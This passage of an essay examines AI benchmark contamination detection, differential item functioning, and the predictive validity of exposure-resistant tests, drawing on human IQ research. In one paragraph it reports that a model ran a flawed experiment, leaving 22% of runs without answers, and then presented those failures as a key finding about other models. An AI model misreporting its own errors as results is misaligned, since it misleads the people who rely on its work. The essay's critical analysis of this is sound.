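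One method, LLM Dataset Inference, combines many weak signs of memorisation and compares the suspected questions with similar ones the model has not seen. It worked well when the two sets were similar. It correctly indicated that OLMo 2, an open model, had trained on GSM8K's practice questions. But it also wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 had trained on the practice questions of MMLU and DROP, a reading benchmark, probably because the practice and test questions in those benchmarks differ in style or difficulty.

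Post-Hoc Dataset Inference replaces unseen questions with imitations written by another model. When that model had 2,000 documents to learn from, its imitations were easy to tell from the originals, and only 12 of 32 verdicts were correct. With far more text, the number correct rose to 23, but few benchmarks are large enough to supply that much.

CoDeC flagged all the material from The Pile, a large training collection, including the portions the models had not trained on. It seems to detect familiarity with a type of text better than exposure to particular items. This may explain why it did so well in the comparison by Lau and colleagues, where the unseen datasets were separate collections rather than other parts of the same collection.

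In the OLMo 2 trials, none of the three methods did as well as always answering "not trained on this", which would have been right in 15 of 18 cases. Zarzecki and colleagues ran the methods with standard settings, so careful tuning might help, but an outside auditor who does not know the right answers has little basis for tuning.

Singh cites research finding that contamination is harder to detect after modern post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lau and colleagues found that the signal mostly survived this stage, but they tested older models with relatively simple post-training.

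### Comparing models item by item

AI evaluators could instead do as psychometricians do and look only at the answers, which requires no special access. Evaluators already use item response models to put benchmarks on a common scale, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Xiao and Cheng define a contaminated item as one that is easier for models that memorised it than for other models of equal ability. This is differential item functioning with the exposed models as the group. Xiao and Cheng could apply the definition because their models included some that other researchers had contaminated on purpose.

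An ordinary audit has too few models for these checks. Testing bodies usually want hundreds of people in each group. Suppose an evaluator has five models that may have seen a benchmark and five that have not. The strongest possible evidence that an item leaked would be a perfect split, where the first five all get it right and the other five all get it wrong. If half the models solve each item and exposure plays no role, this happens by chance once in 252 items, or about twice in a 500-item benchmark, so even a perfect split would not identify a leaked item with any confidence.

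Running each model a thousand times gives a precise estimate of its accuracy but does not increase the number of models. Five versions of the same base model should not be counted as five independent models, since they share most of their training and will often succeed and fail on the same items. If one company's models do unusually well on geometry, they may have seen the questions or may just be good at geometry.

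An unexposed group may not exist either, because every recent model could have trained on a popular public benchmark. Models that predate the benchmark are unexposed, but they are usually so much weaker that few of them can match a recent model's total score. Researchers can create a proper comparison by training the same model with and without the items, as Singh did, but they can't do this with a finished commercial model.

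The deepest difficulty would remain even with thousands of models. Matching by total score assumes that most items are clean. Suppose exposure makes every leaked item easier by 1.0 on the log-odds scale, and the items are otherwise alike. Matching the exposed models with unexposed ones then gives roughly these results:

| Share of items leaked | Leaked items look easier by | Clean items look harder by |
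|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0 | – |

Although the leaked items stand out when 10% have leaked, the clean items stand out when 90% have, and an evaluator might conclude that the clean items were unfair to the exposed models. Testing bodies often remove flagged items from the total and match test-takers again, a procedure called criterion refinement, which Zwick also reviews. In the 90% case, this would remove the clean items and match on the leaked ones. When every item has leaked, an exposed model gives exactly the answers expected of an unexposed model whose ability is 1.0 higher, so the answers can't be used to tell the two apart.

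An evaluator can avoid this problem only by knowing from another source that certain items are clean, for example because they were written after the models' training ended. Matching on those items alone would make every leaked item look easier by the full 1.0, even if 90% of the benchmark had leaked. If the benchmark has no clean items left, the evaluator has to bring some in from outside, as in an audit test.

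## Whether exposure-resistant tests predict performance elsewhere

An evaluator could remove every leaked item from a benchmark and still have a score that predicts nothing useful. Removing the effects of exposure can also remove knowledge from what the test measures, and knowledge is often a large part of what makes a person or a model good at a job.

### Three kinds of validity

Suppose a firm wants a test for tax advisers. The test has content validity if its questions cover the important parts of the job, not just sales tax. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with other accepted measures of the same skill, such as a professional exam. It has predictive validity if its scores predict something outside the test, such as how many mistakes the advisers make next year.

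If candidates start sharing the questions, the firm could switch to abstract puzzles. Nobody would have seen the answers, but the test would no longer cover tax. The firm would have to check whether it still predicts who will make a good adviser, which it might.

### Predicting grades and job performance

Psychologists have often checked this in people. *Intelligence and school grades* (Roth, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 240 samples with about 105,000 participants in total. After corrections for measurement error and for samples with a narrow range of ability, non-verbal tests correlated 0.44 with grades, verbal tests 0.53, and tests with both kinds of material 0.60. Non-verbal tests therefore account for about 19% of the variation in grades (0.44 squared), and mixed tests for 36%.

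The difference seems to be larger at work. In a 2011 dissertation, Bennett Postlethwaite pooled studies of fluid ability (reasoning about new problems) and crystallized ability (using what one has learned). Job performance had a correlation of 0.27 with tests of fluid ability and 0.49 with tests of crystallized ability. For performance in job training, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.70.

These figures are probably too high. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that researchers had overcorrected for the narrow range of ability among people who get hired. They estimated the validity of cognitive tests in general at 0.31, down from the usual 0.51. This revision could change the size of the gap between the two kinds of test, but it gives no particular reason to expect fluid tests to predict performance better.

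Even a perfect test of reasoning can predict performance less well than one that also measures knowledge, when a job requires both. Suppose reasoning and knowledge matter equally in a job, have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and together explain half the variation in performance, with the rest coming from other things, such as effort. A perfect measure of reasoning would then have a correlation of 0.61 with performance, and a perfect measure of both would have a correlation of 0.71.

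Verbal tests also predict grades partly because schools teach and examine in words. FLUX, the Luxembourg test with almost no language, correlated much better with children's maths results than with their German reading. The overlap between verbal tests and schoolwork helps in forecasting next year's grades in the same school. But it also makes children who could do much better with different teaching harder to find, and a culture-reduced test is better for identifying them.

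### Whether Raven's measures general ability

Another reason supporters have often given for using Raven's matrices is that they measure general ability (Spearman's g) almost perfectly. If so, one wordless test could replace a whole set of tests. Gilles Gignac tested this claim in *Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence* (2015), using three large samples of people who had taken Raven's and other tests.

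He estimated that about 50% of the variation in Raven's scores was shared with g, which implies a correlation of about 0.7. About 10% was shared only with other tests of fluid ability, about 25% was specific to Raven's test, and the rest was measurement error. He also estimated that four short subtests from the Wechsler IQ scales take 14 minutes together and have a correlation of 0.93 with g.

It is reasonable not to treat 50% as an exact figure, because g depends on which other tests are in the set. If most of them involve words or school knowledge, the common factor will reflect those more heavily, and an abstract test like Raven's will look less central. But this does little to support the idea of a pure test, because the part specific to Raven's is reliable variation that the other tests do not share.

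Practice can raise the part of a score that is specific to the test's format, and a single-format test cannot show when this has happened. Using several formats helps because the format-specific parts partly cancel out in the total score.

### Values in the choice of tasks

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that designers cannot avoid ethical values when deciding which outcomes a test should predict. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and praises, like "open-minded" or "healthy". Researchers defend IQ tests by showing that scores predict health, education and occupation, which they chose because people care about them.

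SuperGLUE, an older language benchmark, averaged scores on eight tasks and presented the average as a measure of progress towards general language understanding. Critics argued that its designers had picked the tasks largely for convenience. HELM, a much larger project, openly chose tasks such as detecting toxic language for their social importance.

Two recent benchmarks of professional work differ in whose work they include. OpenAI's GDPval took 30 tasks from each of 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call sampling by share of GDP a mistake. They chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. Both choices are defensible,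 but a civil servant would learn little from the second benchmark.

Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If a school gives more resources to children with high IQ scores, those children will probably do better, and the test will appear to have predicted their success. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li see a similar loop in AI, where benchmarks that favour one type of model attract money and effort to that type, which then improves its scores.

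They want designers to consider these choices openly and document them. They commend HELM for stating that its categories are contested, reporting several measures instead of accuracy alone, and listing what it leaves out. This is good advice, but many questions still require evidence. For example, a hospital that cares most about missed diagnoses still needs evidence that a benchmark predicts them.

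### What language-model benchmarks measure

Few benchmark designers have collected that sort of evidence. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 for construct validity, meaning how well a score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure.

About 78% of the benchmarks defined that ability, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are rough, because when two reviewers judged the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

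Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability precisely and testing its parts separately. If a reasoning benchmark also requires factual knowledge, the designer should test that knowledge on its own, so that missing knowledge isn't mistaken for poor reasoning. They also warn about reusing existing exams as benchmarks. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score does not show that a model can handle awkward ones.

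Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same ability rank models similarly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should produce more similar rankings than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Often they did not, and in some cases rankings were more similar between benchmarks with the same answer format than between benchmarks of the same ability.

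When scored for accuracy, the social bias test BBQ ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model, so the score readers take as a measure of bias may actually measure reasoning.

The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and this wide range raises the correlations between all capability benchmarks. Reasoning and knowledge scores might correlate less among models of similar strength. Until someone shows this, the word "reasoning" in a benchmark's name is weak evidence that the benchmark isolates reasoning.

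### From puzzles to work

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how well ARC-AGI scores predict performance at real work. The Epoch Capabilities Index includes ARC-AGI-1, and the steep curve that Epoch fitted to it suggests that its scores rise along with those on other benchmarks. But agreement with other tests is little evidence of how well a model would do at a job.

Haznitrama and colleagues studied a closely related question using tests adapted from neuropsychology. These included matrices, a search for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. Scores correlated positively with standard benchmarks but also captured something distinct. However, the study tested only ten models. With so few, an observed correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.89.

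Epoch AI has tried measuring work directly, using tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models against the standard they expect of employees. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65% of the points on the marking guides. GPT-6 Astra clearly fell short of that standard, despite its near-perfect play on ARC-AGI-3.

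In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A human researcher who did this would probably have lost the reader's trust, however good the rest of the work was. Hong and colleagues therefore count a score of 65% as a failure, since someone still has to find and fix the mistakes.

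The next month, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on Epoch's work and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, though the two tie at the top of the index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

That last result is partly due to how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, and now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove each task that models master, "none met the standard" will stay true for a long time. The work also comes from one small research organisation, so the same model may not do best at a law firm.

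### Easy questions asked repeatedly

A worker also has to be reliable, and most benchmarks do not measure reliability. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. They ran each question six times on each of 18 models.

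The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 answers in all. Suppose a model gets one question right on five of its six tries. Its ordinary score for that question is 83%, but its consistency score is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four tries contain no mistake. The family score is the product of the four questions' consistency scores.

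The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged only 86% on the family score. Some drop is inevitable. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The models did better because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions, some of which they failed every time.

The questions are a biased sample of easy ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. The results therefore don't give the error rate on ordinary simple requests. The comparison with people is also less favorable to people than the title implies. Individuals got 91% of the original questions right, but this was after the researchers had removed those that fewer than three in four people solved, and individuals were not required to answer each question correctly 16 times.

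People's accuracy and models' accuracy were negatively correlated across question types, at −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models struggled to count objects, which people found easy. This is a good reason not to assume that correlations found among people also hold for AI. A person who does well on hard reasoning problems can probably manage simpler tasks too, but a model that does well on them may still miscount objects.

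Prior exposure even lowered some scores. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one. A benchmark containing only the well-known version would have marked those answers correct.

The table compares the two models that tied on the index, using the ARC-AGI-3 results from December:

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
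|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 81.2% | 70.3% |
| Epoch's work tasks | 82% | 65% |
| Humanity's First Exam, single tries | 93.4% | 97.8% |
| Humanity's First Exam, all 16 answers right | 73.7% | 92.4% |

ARC-AGI-3 and the work tasks rank the two models in the same order, but two unrelated tests would do so half the time. A prediction based on GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score with the Provider Adapter would have picked the wrong winner or none. Missing answers, including refusals, explain only about 3 points of Fable's shortfall in family score.

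### Isolating reasoning or sampling the work

Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) reports on a workshop whose organisers want evaluators to infer a model's underlying traits from patterns across many tests, as psychologists do with people. This approach is attractive because a trait should also apply to tasks nobody has tested. A set of accounting tasks, by contrast, shows little about how a model would handle a job that did not exist when the designers wrote the tasks.

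It is hard to know what the traits are. The organisers asked participants to stand in different parts of the room according to their views, and found almost no agreement on what "reasoning" means for an AI system or whether it exists. Psychologists still disagree about what Raven's test measures, despite a century of data from very large numbers of people.

The alternative is to sample the work that models will do and control exposure by other means. The benchmarks that Brand and Burnham reviewed vary in how well they control exposure. The Remote Labor Index publishes only 10 of its 240 real freelance projects. GDPval publishes 220 of its 1,320 tasks. APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, publishes all 480.

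The best score on APEX-Agents was 30% in February 2026. The leaderboard in *APEX Benchmarks*, from the test's maker, Mercor, now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, though on a revised version of the test. Models have improved a great deal since February, but because every task is public, outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise came from preparing for the test.

Answers to tasks based on real work can leak in other ways. Some finished freelance projects are online, where a model with web access might find them, so the Remote Labor Index blocks those pages. About 5% of GDPval tasks require a view from a date that has since passed, such as an outlook for energy markets in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. The model gets one set of instructions and can't ask the client what they meant.

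It is easier to decide which exposure to worry about when a test samples the work itself. A model trained on a lot of Django code will be better at fixing Django, both in the test and afterwards, so an employer should want that advantage to count. A model that has memorized the published fix for one test problem gains nothing outside the test. New tasks from the same kind of work remove the benefit of memorized fixes but keep the benefit of familiarity with Django, whereas a test built from abstract puzzles removes both.

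For choosing a model to do a job, fresh samples of that job are therefore the better guide, if they are repeated often enough to show how reliable the model is. The same is true for judging whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, since it would use everything it knows in the attack. Tests that strip out knowledge suit a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method improved learning or only added facts. They also help in guessing how models will handle unfamiliar problems, where there is no past work to sample.

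To check whether exposure-resistant tests predict performance elsewhere, evaluators could record many models' scores on puzzles, knowledge tests and work samples at release, then measure months later how often people accepted the models' work without corrections. Employers have run similar studies on job applicants for about a century. A study of AI models would need to cover enough unrelated developers that the result did not depend on three or four companies' training methods.
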